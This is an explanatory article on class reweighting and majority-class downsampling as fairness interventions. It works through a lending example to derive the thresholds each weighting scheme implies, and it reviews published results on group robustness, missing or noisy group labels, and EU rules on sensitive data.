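# Class reweighting and majority-class downsampling as fairness interventions, in classifiers and in language models

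## How uneven training data leads to unequal errors

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a case, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, a comment is toxic, or an X-ray shows pneumonia. Most classifiers learn from past cases with known labels, which rarely include equal numbers of each kind. Healthy X-rays outnumber diseased ones, and some kinds of people appear in the records far less often than others. A classifier trained on such data tends to make more mistakes on the rare cases. Class reweighting and majority-class downsampling are two of the simplest remedies. Reweighting makes each mistake on a rare case count for more during training, while downsampling discards examples of the common class until the classes are about the same size. Both methods come from older work on rare labels, and researchers in algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions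 treat different groups of people, now also apply them to groups.

The outcome label that a classifier predicts is the class. A group is a set of people, or of texts by or about them, that share a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. A cell is one combination of class and group. The base rate is the share of positive examples in a population or group. A lender with records of 10,000 past applicants gives a simple case:

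| | Positives (repaid) | Negatives (defaulted) | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3,200 | 4,800 | 8,000 | 40% |
| Group B | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Both | 3,600 | 6,400 | 10,000 | 36% |

Here, "positive" means that the applicant repaid. Many risk models instead use it to mean that the applicant defaulted, which would turn every false positive below into a false negative and vice versa.

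### Average loss and the decision threshold

Training needs a loss function, which measures how bad a prediction is. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. A repayer adds about 0.1 to the total loss if the model predicted a 0.9 probability of repaying, and about 2.3 if it predicted 0.1. The training procedure adjusts the model to make the average loss over all examples as low as it can. This is called empirical risk minimisation.

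The average hides a weighting. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, rewrite it as a sum over cells:

L = Σ (n_c / n) × L_c

Here n_c is the number of examples in cell c, n is the number of all examples, and L_c is the average loss inside the cell. With A+ for the repayers of group A, A− for its defaulters, and likewise for group B, the lender's loss is

L = 0.48 L(A−) + 0.32 L(A+) + 0.16 L(B−) + 0.04 L(B+)

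Group B's repayers (B+) carry 4% of the weight in the average loss, while group A's defaulters (A−) carry 48%. Suppose a change to the model would lower the loss in B+ by 0.10 and raise it in A− by 0.01. The improvement in B+ would reduce the average loss by 0.0040, but the decline in A− would add 0.0048. The average would rise by 0.0008, so training that minimizes it selects the model without the change. Accuracy weights these groups the same way. A classifier that refused every repayer in group B and judged everyone else correctly would be 96% accurate.

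A trained classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1. The ideal score for someone with features x is P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of positives among people with those features. A threshold turns the score into a decision, so that a lender approves applicants above it and refuses those below it. A threshold of 1/2 gives the fewest errors. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that this number follows from assuming that a false positive (approving a defaulter) is as bad as a false negative (refusing a repayer). The chapter's lending example assumes that a bad loan loses six times what a good one earns, so the lender breaks even at a score of 6/7, or about 0.86. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so the lender refuses a larger share of the repayers in a group whose scores tend to be low.

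### Measures of unequal error

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compare how a classifier treats two groups. In the formulas below, Y is the true class, Ŷ the decision, R the score and G the group. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives it accepts.

Demographic parity means equal rates of positive prediction across groups:

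P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity is the right goal when both groups have an equal claim to what the classifier allocates, or when past discrimination has shaped the recorded outcomes too much for them to indicate merit. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. A lender can satisfy parity while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, which can happen unintentionally when one group has little training data. Parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. If 40% of group A and 20% of group B would repay, a lender who predicted every outcome correctly would approve the groups at those unequal rates. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give breast cancer as an example where parity makes no sense, since women develop it far more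 often than men.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds instead, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

This suits decisions in which both kinds of error do harm and the recorded outcome is trustworthy. Equal opportunity keeps only the half about positives:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

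Equal opportunity fits cases where the main harm is rejecting someone who deserved approval. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, but it doesn't restrict how people who would default are treated. Critics of equal opportunity and equalized odds point out that the most accurate predictor generally has unequal error rates when base rates differ, so equalizing the rates makes predictions worse for some people. Defenders answer that unequal error rates show who is harmed by the mistakes, and that reporting them gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data.

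Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the cell where the model does worst:

min over y and g of P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, G = g)

In worst-group accuracy, a "group" is a combination of class and demographic group. With two classes and two demographic groups, the four accuracies are each demographic group's true positive and true negative rates. Worst-group accuracy is the measure to use when accuracy must not fall below some floor for any kind of person, however good the average. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Change is Hard* that it trades off against worst-case precision, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct.

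Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed how far the worst cell can lag behind the average in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained standard neural networks on three tasks: telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs with land or water backgrounds, telling blond from dark hair in celebrity portraits (the CelebA dataset), and judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another (MultiNLI).

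| Task | Average test accuracy | Worst-cell test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The same models were at least 99.9% accurate on the training data, even in the worst cell. They had fitted the rare examples without learning a rule that carried over to new ones, and the weighted average alone does not explain this failure. The effect of the weighting appeared when Sagawa and colleagues penalised large parameters so heavily that the image models could no longer fit everything. Models trained in the ordinary way then fitted the rare cells poorly, with worst-cell training accuracy of 35.7% on birds and 40.4% on hair colour, while average accuracy stayed high.

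Part of the gap depends on how carefully people tune the model. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random settings for each method and picked the best by worst-cell accuracy on held-out data. Ordinary training then reached 85.5% in the worst cell on birds and 79.7% on hair colour, but only 67.6% on sentence pairs. This tuning needs group labels for the held-out data.

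Calibration concerns the score and not the decision. A score is calibrated if predicted probabilities match observed frequencies:

P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r, for every score r

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed rate of repayment, so that 30% of applicants with a score of 0.3 repay. Calibration by group means that this holds within each group. It is the appropriate criterion when someone uses the score as a probability, for instance to set an interest rate. Ordinary training often comes close to calibration by group, provided the features reveal group membership. When base rates differ between groups, however, a score generally cannot have both calibration by group and equal error rates.

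### A rare class, a small group, and a class that is rarer in one group

The lender's data are uneven in three ways. Positives are the smaller class, group B is the smaller group, and positives are rarer in group B than in group A. These can occur separately, though people often group them all under "imbalance". Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets, and found that existing methods improve results for the worst-served subpopulations under some kinds of imbalance but not others.

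Take the rare class first. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, use Bayes' rule to split the ideal score into two parts:

log-odds of the score = log ρ + Φ(x)

The odds ρ are the ratio of positives to negatives in the training data. The evidence Φ(x) is the logarithm of how much more common the features x are among positives than among negatives. For the lender, ρ is 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56, so an applicant passes a threshold of 1/2 only with features at least 1.78 times as common among repayers as among defaulters. If only one applicant in a hundred repaid, the features would have to be 99 times as common. Rare positives therefore lower scores in both groups. These low scores lead to the fewest mistakes if future applicants have the same proportions of repayers and defaulters, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. They cause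 harm when missing a positive is worse than a false alarm, or when the training data contain a smaller share of positives than the population where the lender will use the model.

When one group is small, the model may also learn a rule that fits only the large group. For example, 100 applicants might have identical recorded features, with 36 of the 90 in group A repaying and 8 of the 10 in group B. A model that does not see group membership would score them all at 0.44 and refuse them. With 50 applicants from each group and the same repayment rates, it would score them all at 0.60 and approve them. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this: under technical conditions, the gap in true positive rates grows at least in proportion to how far the majority's share exceeds one half. The main condition is that, just below the decision boundary, members of the small group are more likely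 to be positive than members of the large group with the same features. In the lender's data, group B's lower base rate works against that condition, so the group's small size alone need not harm its repayers.

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of group size in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks to detect 14 chest diseases in X-rays, varying the share of female patients from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. The number of images per disease was equal for the two sexes, so neither a rare class nor a difference in base rates could explain the result. They measured performance as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores above a healthy one. When one sex supplied only a quarter of the training images, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than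 with balanced data. A balanced training set worked about as well for each sex as one made up entirely of that sex's images.

Other datasets do not show the effect, or show it only for some attributes. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models for four image and text tasks on datasets of fixed size, varying one subgroup's share from 0% to 100%. On one set of chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the further training included any. On a set of skin images, accuracy for pictures from one source dropped by almost 10% when the further training left them out. Scarcity in the earlier training data, poor initial accuracy and class imbalance within the subgroup are common explanations, but they did not predict which subgroups would benefit. The distance between the two subgroups in the model's internal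 representations was a better predictor. If the model already represents them alike, what it learns from one carries over to the other.

The disagreement with the earlier X-ray study may be smaller than it looks. Alloula and colleagues started with models already trained on a random sample of the whole dataset, while Larrazabal and colleagues started with a network trained on general photographs. A group's share of the data probably matters more when the model has not already been trained on examples from that group.

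The last kind of imbalance, a class that is rarer in one group than in another, can occur even when no group is small and no class is rare overall. It can outweigh the other kinds, as in the hair-colour data, where Idrissi and colleagues count 24.2% blonds among the women and 2.0% among the men. Men make up 42% of the portraits, but blond men make up less than 1%.

For the lender, the odds of repayment are 0.67 in group A and 0.25 in group B, an odds ratio (OR) of 2.67. Ma and colleagues work out what would happen if the training data gained extra positives from group B until its base rate matched group A's, which here means about 667 more repayers. The log-odds of the score at features x would rise by

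log(1 + (OR − 1) × ω(x))

where ω(x) is group B's share of the positives with those features. Where group B supplies all of them, the rise is log 2.67, enough to lift a score of 0.27 to 0.50. Where it supplies none, nothing changes. The original data thus act like a stricter threshold for people who resemble group B's repayers, even though the model never sees the group label.

In a simulation with 3,000 people per group, Ma and colleagues cut group B's positives step by step from 1,500 to 30. The gap in true positive rates first widened, then narrowed at the extreme because the model had begun to miss positives in both groups. A small gap can therefore reflect poor performance for both groups.

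Counts alone don't show whether such a difference should be corrected. Yang and colleagues use the term "spurious correlation" only for a link between attribute and class that exists in the training data but not when the model is used. If group B's applicants will keep repaying half as often, the model has learned something true about the population, but if the difference comes from how the lender gathered its records, the model will apply a false pattern to each new decision.

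### What balancing removes, and what people call it

Class balancing makes each class contribute equally to training, without using group labels. It corrects for the rare class but leaves the odds ratio between the groups at 2.67, because it multiplies the positives in both groups by the same factor. Giving each group equal total weight corrects for the small group but leaves the base rates at 40% and 20%. Kamiran–Calders reweighing (2012) chooses weights that make group and class statistically independent. Both groups then have the overall base rate of 36%, but group B still has only a fifth of the total weight. Joint balancing gives each of the four combinations of group and class a quarter of the total weight, which removes the class imbalance, the group imbalance and the difference in base rates.

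Giving each cell equal weight does not guarantee that the groups will have equal error rates. Ma and colleagues point out that joint balancing changes how much each cell counts, but not the people in it. If group B's repayers look more like defaulters than group A's repayers do, a gap in error rates remains. The model trained on the original data may also stay more accurate than one trained on balanced data when both are tested on the original population, where the large cells still dominate the error count.

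Any of these schemes can be carried out in three ways. Downsampling discards examples of the larger classes or cells before training. Oversampling draws examples of the smaller ones more often. Loss weighting keeps every example and multiplies its loss by a weight.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the names of these methods can mislead. They call the three procedures subsetting, upsampling and upweighting. Idrissi and colleagues call subsetting "subsampling" and upsampling "reweighting", because they reweight the chance of drawing an example. Han and colleagues use "instance reweighting" to mean loss weighting, and Ionescu and colleagues use "reweighting" for the Kamiran–Calders scheme in particular. A result about "reweighting" may therefore concern upsampling, loss weighting or the Kamiran–Calders scheme.

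The term "group" is just as confusing. Sagawa et al., Idrissi et al. and LaBonte et al. all use it to mean a cell, so their "group balancing" is joint balancing. A lender who took the phrase to mean giving groups A and B equal weight would leave the difference between 40% and 20% unchanged.

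## Choosing what to balance: classes, groups or both

Every balancing scheme comes down to one weight per cell. If w_c is the weight on each example in cell c, the training loss becomes

L = Σ (n_c / n) × w_c × L_c

P(y) is the share of all examples in class y, P(g) is the share in group g, and P(y, g) is the share in the cell for class y and group g. The formulas below assume two classes and two groups. Each scheme's weights average 1 over the lender's 10,000 applicants, so the schemes differ only in how they divide the same total weight.

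### Six sets of weights

Class balancing gives each class half of the total:

w = 1 / (2 P(y))

Balancing the classes by reweighting gives each repayer a weight of 1.39 and each defaulter a weight of 0.78. Downsampling instead keeps all 3,600 repayers and a random 3,600 of the 6,400 defaulters (56.25%).

Balancing the group totals gives each group half:

w = 1 / (2 P(g))

Everyone in group A gets a weight of 0.625 and everyone in group B gets 2.5. Because group B has the lower base rate, its extra weight also reduces the overall share of repayers, already the rare class, from 36% to 30%.

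A third scheme makes the groups equal within each class:

w = P(y) / (2 P(y, g))

Repayers still have 36% of the total weight and defaulters 64%, but groups A and B now have equal weight within each class. Han and colleagues call this conditional balance and trace it to earlier work on image recognition.

Joint balancing gives every cell a quarter:

w = 1 / (4 P(y, g))

Equal opportunity concerns only positives, so Han and colleagues proposed an objective that equalises the groups among the positives and leaves the negatives alone:

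w = P(y) / (2 P(y, g)) for positives, and w = 1 for negatives

Group A's repayers get a weight of 0.5625 and group B's get 4.5, which gives the two groups' average cross-entropy on repayers equal weight in the loss. Because a group's average tends to fall as its true positive rate rises, this should stop the larger group's true positive rate from dominating. But the loss is only indirectly linked to equal true positive rates, since it adds the two averages and has no term for the difference between them. A model can also reduce the loss by raising its predicted probabilities for repayers it already approves.

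Kamiran–Calders reweighing compares how common a cell would be if group and class were independent with how common it is:

w = P(y) P(g) / P(y, g)

If group and class were independent, group B's repayers would make up 0.2 × 0.36 = 7.2% of the data. They make up 4%, so the scheme gives each a weight of 7.2 / 4 = 1.8 and leaves everyone's label unchanged.

The table shows all the weights, and the base rate of each group in the weighted data.

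| Scheme | A, repaid | A, defaulted | B, repaid | B, defaulted | Base rate, A | Base rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Class balancing | 1.39 | 0.78 | 1.39 | 0.78 | 54.2% | 30.8% |
| Balanced group totals | 0.625 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 40% | 20% |
| Equal groups within each class | 0.5625 | 0.67 | 4.5 | 2 | 36% | 36% |
| Joint balancing | 0.78 | 0.52 | 6.25 | 1.56 | 50% | 50% |
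| Equal-opportunity objective | 0.5625 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 27.3% | 52.9% |
| Kamiran–Calders reweighing | 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 36% | 36% |

Several of these schemes are built from the same parts. The joint weight is a product of three others:

1 / (4 P(y, g)) = [P(y) P(g) / P(y, g)] × [1 / (2 P(g))] × [1 / (2 P(y))]

For group B's repayers, this is 1.8 × 2.5 × 1.39 = 6.25. The Kamiran–Calders factor removes the difference in base rates, the second corrects for the small group, and the third corrects for the rare class. Leaving out the third gives equal groups within each class. A lender can therefore choose which imbalances to correct, and doesn't need joint balancing if only one is a problem.

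Joint balancing also produces the most extreme weights. A repayer in group B counts twelve times as much as a defaulter in group A. If the records held only 40 group B repayers instead of 400, a quarter of the training loss would depend on those 40 people. For this reason, Han and colleagues warn that the method is very sensitive to the size of the smallest cells.

Downsampling does not always reproduce the weights in the table. To equalise the groups within each class, the lender would cut group A's repayers to 400 and its defaulters to 1,600, matching group B. That leaves 4,000 applicants and a base rate of 20% in both groups, compared with 36% under loss weighting, because downsampling removes a larger proportion of repayers than of defaulters. To restore 36%, the lender would have to cut the defaulters further, to about 711 per group. Joint downsampling keeps 400 applicants per cell,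 or 1,600 of the original 10,000.

### What class balancing can and cannot change

Take all applicants with the same recorded features, and let p be the share of them who repay. The lender keeps every repayer and a random fraction κ of the defaulters. The odds of repayment among these applicants change from p / (1 − p) to

p / (κ (1 − p))

With κ = 0.5625, the odds rise by a factor of 1.78 in both groups, so the odds ratio between them stays at 2.67. Group A's odds go from 0.67 to 1.19 and group B's from 0.25 to 0.44, which gives the base rates of 54.2% and 30.8% in the table.

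A model trained on the balanced data approves an applicant when the new odds are at least 1. That happens when p / (1 − p) is at least 0.5625, or in other words when

p ≥ κ / (1 + κ) = 0.36

So in large samples, class balancing leaves everyone's rank unchanged and has the same effect on decisions as keeping the original model and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.36. The new threshold always equals the overall base rate. Loss weighting has the same effect because it also multiplies the odds by 1.39 / 0.78, or 1.78.

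This equivalence holds only if the model is flexible enough to fit the true probabilities and has enough data to estimate them. If the model is too simple, the weights also affect which patterns it fits, and if data is scarce, discarding some of it makes the estimates noisier.

Lowering a common threshold can still narrow a gap between groups. Suppose the lender's original model gives only three scores, all of them calibrated in both groups:

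| Score | Applicants, A | Repayers, A | Applicants, B | Repayers, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3,600 | 2,160 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 2,000 | 800 | 500 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 2,400 | 240 | 1,400 | 140 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves only applicants with a score of 0.6. The true positive rate is 67.5% in group A and 15% in group B. At 0.36, the lender also approves those with a score of 0.4, and the rates rise to 92.5% and 65%. The gap falls from 52.5 points to 27.5 because half of group B's repayers have a score of 0.4, compared with a quarter of group A's.

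Other fairness measures do not improve. The gap in false positive rates grows from 27.5 points to about 34, and the gap in approval rates stays at exactly 40 points.

Balancing the classes can also widen the gap in true positive rates. Suppose that only 40 of group B's repayers scored 0.4, and that the 300 below them were among 1,800 applicants who scored about 0.17. Group B's true positive rate would then rise by 10 points and group A's by 25, widening the gap from 52.5 points to 67.5. Before balancing the classes to help a group, the lender can check how many of each group's repayers score between the overall base rate and one half.

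### What group-dependent weights do to the threshold

The effect of group-dependent weights is easiest to work out when the model takes the group as an input, since it can then adjust the scores of each group separately. For an applicant from group g, the weights multiply the odds of repayment by

w(repaid, g) / w(defaulted, g)

Under Kamiran–Calders reweighing, this ratio equals the overall odds divided by the group's own odds. Ionescu and colleagues write it as a shift in log-odds:

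shift for group g = log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of group g's base rate

For group A, the shift is log 0.5625 − log 0.667 = −0.17. For group B, it is log 0.5625 − log 0.25 = +0.81. Scores in each group move toward the overall base rate. The smaller group's scores move further because the larger group dominates the overall rate, which also affects which group the change harms. Ionescu and colleagues note that the formula holds in large samples for a correctly specified logistic regression without a penalty on its coefficients.

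The shifts amount to separate thresholds on the original probabilities. Group A's applicants need a probability of 0.542 and group B's need 0.308. In the example with three scores, the lender would approve applicants from group A who score 0.6 and applicants from group B who score 0.4 or above. The true positive rates would be almost equal, at 67.5% for group A and 65% for group B.

Approval rates would still differ, at 45% and 30%, because the weights do not change the features of the people in each cell. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, where one group was more likely to have the predicted condition, reweighing cut the gap in positive predictions from 4.1 points to 2.1. A lender that wants strict demographic parity would need to do more than reweigh.

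The same calculation gives the thresholds for every scheme:

| Scheme | Threshold, A | Threshold, B |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Balanced group totals | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Class balancing | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Kamiran–Calders reweighing | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Equal groups within each class | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Joint balancing | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Equal-opportunity objective | 0.64 | 0.18 |

Balancing the group totals changes nothing here, because it multiplies a group's positives and negatives by the same number. It can help only when the same rule must apply to both groups, or when the model fits the small group badly for some other reason. Balancing classes and groups jointly sets each group's threshold at that group's own base rate.

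The equal-opportunity objective multiplies group B's odds by 4.5 and group A's by 0.5625, which more than reverses the original difference in base rates. In the three-score example, the lender would refuse everyone in group A, including applicants with a 60% chance of repaying, and approve 65% of group B's repayers. Kamiran–Calders reweighing comes much closer to equal opportunity in this case. Using only three scores makes the example extreme, but the thresholds of 0.64 for group A and 0.18 for group B do not depend on those scores.

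Many models do not take the group as an input, either because the developer wants to treat similar applicants alike or because nobody will know the group when the model is in use. The weights then affect scores only through features that are related to group membership. With Kamiran–Calders weights, the odds for applicants with features x change by the factor

[0.9 (1 − ω) + 1.8 ω] / [1.07 (1 − ν) + 0.8 ν]

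where ω is group B's share of the repayers with those features and ν is its share of the defaulters. If everyone with those features belongs to group B, the factor is 2.25, the same as before. If the features reveal nothing about group within either class, ω is 1/9 and ν is 1/4, as in the data as a whole, and the factor is exactly 1. Reweighing then has no effect at all. Real features usually fall somewhere in between, so some members of group A who resemble group B's applicants benefit too, and members of group B with untypical records benefit less. Ionescu and colleagues likewise caution that the effect may differ when the group is not an input.

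### Tests on biographies and tweets

Han and colleagues compared several of these schemes on a dataset of short online biographies. The task is to predict which of 28 occupations a person has, and the groups are men and women. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, without further training to turn each biography into a list of numbers, then trained a small neural network to predict the occupation from those numbers. They measured unfairness as the root mean square, across occupations, of the difference between men's and women's true positive rates.

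No single one of the 28 occupations is "the positive class", so Han and colleagues treated each as positive in turn. This turns the equal-opportunity objective into balancing the groups within each class. They did not test reweighting only one class, so their results provide little evidence about the reversal calculated above.

Each entry below gives accuracy and then the gap in true positive rates.

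| Scheme | Loss weighting (257,000 biographies) | Downsampling (biographies left) |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 82.3% / 16.0 | – |
| Balanced group totals | 82.3% / 15.6 | 82.1% / 15.9 (237,000) |
| Joint balancing | 74.7% / 7.4 | 66.1% / 10.9 (5,000) |
| Equal-opportunity objective | 75.7% / 13.9 | 79.4% / 9.7 (37,000) |

Balancing the total numbers of men and women made almost no difference to the gap, as expected, since those totals were already similar. The gap comes from occupations in which one sex is rare, and only the schemes based on occupation and sex together reduced it.

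Joint balancing by loss weighting gave the smallest gap but lowered accuracy by 7.6 points. Part of that drop comes from giving every occupation equal weight, however rare, which is a correction unrelated to sex. The equal-opportunity objective omits this correction. With downsampling, it reduced the gap by 6.3 points and accuracy by 2.9 points, which Han and colleagues judged the best trade-off.

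That conclusion depends on the procedure as well as the objective. For the equal-opportunity objective, loss weighting gave lower accuracy than downsampling and left a gap of 13.9, even though it used seven times as much data. The paper's main comparison is between downsampling for equal opportunity and loss weighting for joint balancing, so it changes both the objective and the procedure. When both objectives used loss weighting, joint balancing had a far smaller gap at nearly the same accuracy.

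*Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) repeated part of the comparison on the same task, averaging ten runs per method. Without balancing, accuracy was 82.2% and the gap was 16.7. Downsampling to equal groups within each occupation gave an accuracy of 78.5% and a gap of 9.2, and joint balancing by loss weighting gave 76.2% and 8.6. The results followed the same pattern, but this is not an independent replication because the two papers share authors, data and much of the setup. Both papers also predate current language models.

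Shen and colleagues also tested methods that adjust the weights during training. One of their own adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L + λ Σ |L(y, g) − L(y)|

L(y, g) is the average loss in a cell, L(y) is the average loss in its class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the penalty raises the weight of whichever group has the higher loss within a class and lowers the weight of the other. Weight doesn't depend on group size, so a small group that already has low loss gets no extra weight. On the biographies, this gave 81.5% accuracy and a gap of 12.8. FairBatch, an earlier method that changes how often training draws from each cell according to the current gap, did better on both, with 81.8% and 10.8. Both methods lost less than a point of accuracy, while the fixed schemes lost four to six points but reached smaller gaps. Developers can also adjust λ, whereas the fixed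 weights give only one result for each dataset.

The same two teams used a second dataset that isolates the link between group and class. It contains 100,000 tweets, half happy and half sad, and half in a style typical of African American English. Happy tweets in that style make up 40% of the data and sad ones 10%, and the proportions are reversed for Standard American English. Balancing the classes or the group totals would change nothing, because both are already equal. Equalising the groups within each class, making group and class independent, and balancing the cells all give the same weights, 0.625 for the common cells and 2.5 for the rare ones.

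In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, joint balancing by loss weighting reduced the gap on the tweets from 40.2 to 14.7 and raised accuracy from 72.1% to 76.2%. Accuracy rose because all four cells of the test set were the same size, so the link between dialect and mood existed only in the training data, and a model that had learned it made more mistakes. Balancing lowered accuracy on the biographies, and a lender can expect the same if future applicants resemble past ones.

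Han and colleagues also used the tweets to test a model that takes the group as an input, with a separate network component for each dialect. Without balancing, adding these components raised the gap from 31.0 to 65.2 and lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 64.8%, because the model could use dialect directly as a sign of mood. With balancing, adding them reduced the gap from 21.5 to 13.8 and raised accuracy from 74.0% to 74.9%. Giving a model the group as an input can therefore narrow or widen the gap, depending on whether the training data still link the group to the class.

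### When group labels are missing

Five of the six schemes require a group label for every training example. Many organisations never collect such labels, and class balancing is the simplest option left. Whether it helps depends on which cell the model serves badly. For the lender, class balancing raises group B repayers' share of the training loss from 4% to 5.6% and lowers group B defaulters' share from 16% to 12.5%. The first change helps if the model tends to reject good applicants in group B, but the second makes things worse if its main fault is approving bad ones.

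In the standard test datasets, a small group can belong to either the rare class or the common one. In the hair-colour data, the smallest group is blond men, who belong to the rare class, so class balancing raises their share. In the bird data, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1, and landbirds photographed over water are a small group within the larger class. LaBonte and colleagues found that downsampling the landbirds reduced worst-group accuracy because it removed more than two thirds of this already small group.

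Idrissi and colleagues compared the options on four datasets. The fourth, which the previous section did not cover, contains online comments, 11.3% of them toxic. It groups comments by whether they mention an identity, such as a religion or race. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Group labels in training | Comments | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 61.3% | 73.5% |
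| Class downsampling | No | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class oversampling | No | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Joint oversampling | Yes | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Joint downsampling | Yes | 71.8% | 78.8% |

Class oversampling recovered about half of the improvement from joint balancing, but the averages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. Among the methods that train without group labels, Idrissi and colleagues report only one statistically clear difference, which is that class downsampling did poorly on the comments. Every method in the table also used group labels on held-out data to choose its settings, and this mattered more than having group labels in training.

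Just Train Twice is one of several methods that try to use a model's mistakes to find neglected examples. It trains a first model briefly, on the assumption that this model will rely on the easiest pattern, such as "a man is not blond". The examples this model gets wrong should mostly be ones that break the pattern. The method then trains a second model on the full data, with those examples repeated several times.

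In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method that retrains only the last layer of an existing network. It first trains a classifier with a strong penalty that drives most coefficients to zero, leaving only the few most useful features, which tend to include the misleading one. It then treats the examples this classifier gets wrong as the minority and gives them extra weight when training a second classifier.

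On some data, the method's performance depended heavily on the choice of penalty. With the intended penalty, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.5% on hair colour and 81.6% on the comments. When Stromberg and colleagues used a more common penalty in the first step, which shrinks coefficients without eliminating them, the figures dropped to 68.4% and 51.2%. The method can find a neglected group only if the first model's mistakes tend to fall in that group, which a developer without any group labels cannot easily check.

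Another approach assumes only that no group is smaller than some fraction α of the data. Li, Yao and colleagues explain in *Alpha and Prejudice* that if a group contains at least Nα of the N examples, its average loss cannot exceed the average of the Nα largest losses in the dataset. Training to reduce that average therefore limits the average loss of every group that is large enough, whoever its members are. For the lender, α would be 0.2, and training would concentrate on the 2,000 applicants with the highest losses.

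The lender can estimate α without learning anybody's group. Each applicant flips a coin in private. On tails they report their group truthfully, and on heads they flip again and report "B" for heads or "A" for tails. If β is the share of "B" answers, then

α = 2β − 1/2

so 35% of "B" answers would imply that group B makes up 20% of applicants. A member of group B is only three times as likely as anyone else to answer "B", so a single answer reveals little.

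Methods that give more weight to high-loss examples can emphasize those with wrong labels or unpredictable outcomes, from which the model learns nothing useful. Li and colleagues also object that the gradient determines how much an example changes the model, and a larger loss does not always mean a larger gradient. In one of their examples, two cases have losses of 0.13 and 0.39 but nearly the same gradient. They propose weighting each example by how much it would help reduce the largest losses, and report better results than with methods based on the loss alone.

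### When group labels are wrong

Some organisations have group labels but cannot rely on them, for example because they guessed ethnicity from names. Stromberg and colleagues worked out what such errors do to joint balancing. They assumed two equally large classes, each with a small minority cell that makes up a share π₀ of all the data, and a probability p that any group label is wrong. The share of the data that appears to belong to each minority cell is then

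(1 − p) π₀ + p (1/2 − π₀)

If π₀ is 2% and 10% of the labels are wrong, 6.6% of the data is labelled as the minority cell. Only 1.8 points of that are real members, and the other 4.8 are mislabelled members of the majority. Downsampling meant to raise the minority cell to 25% of the data therefore raises it to only about 7%. Even a small error rate has a large effect, because the majority is so large that its few mislabelled members outnumber the whole minority.

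Under further assumptions about how the data are distributed, Stromberg and colleagues proved that downsampling and loss weighting lose the same amount of worst-group accuracy as the label noise rate p increases. At p = 1/2, when the labels are pure noise, both give the same worst-group accuracy as no balancing.

They then flipped up to 20% of the group labels in real datasets. On the hair-colour dataset, their method without group labels did better than both label-based methods once 10% of the labels were wrong. On the sentence-pair dataset, the same error rate cancelled most of the benefit of having labels. Errors made little difference on the bird dataset, where the retraining data were already balanced across backgrounds. When all the labels were correct, ignoring them reduced performance only slightly on most of the datasets. All of these methods still needed a small set of examples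 with correct group labels for choosing their settings, so collecting a modest number of reliable labels may be more useful than guessing a large number.

### European law on using sensitive data

European data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so balancing by sex does not require the special permission needed for those categories, though the ordinary rules on personal data still apply.

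The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* allows organisations to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and as far as strictly necessary. It replaces Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the old rule. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

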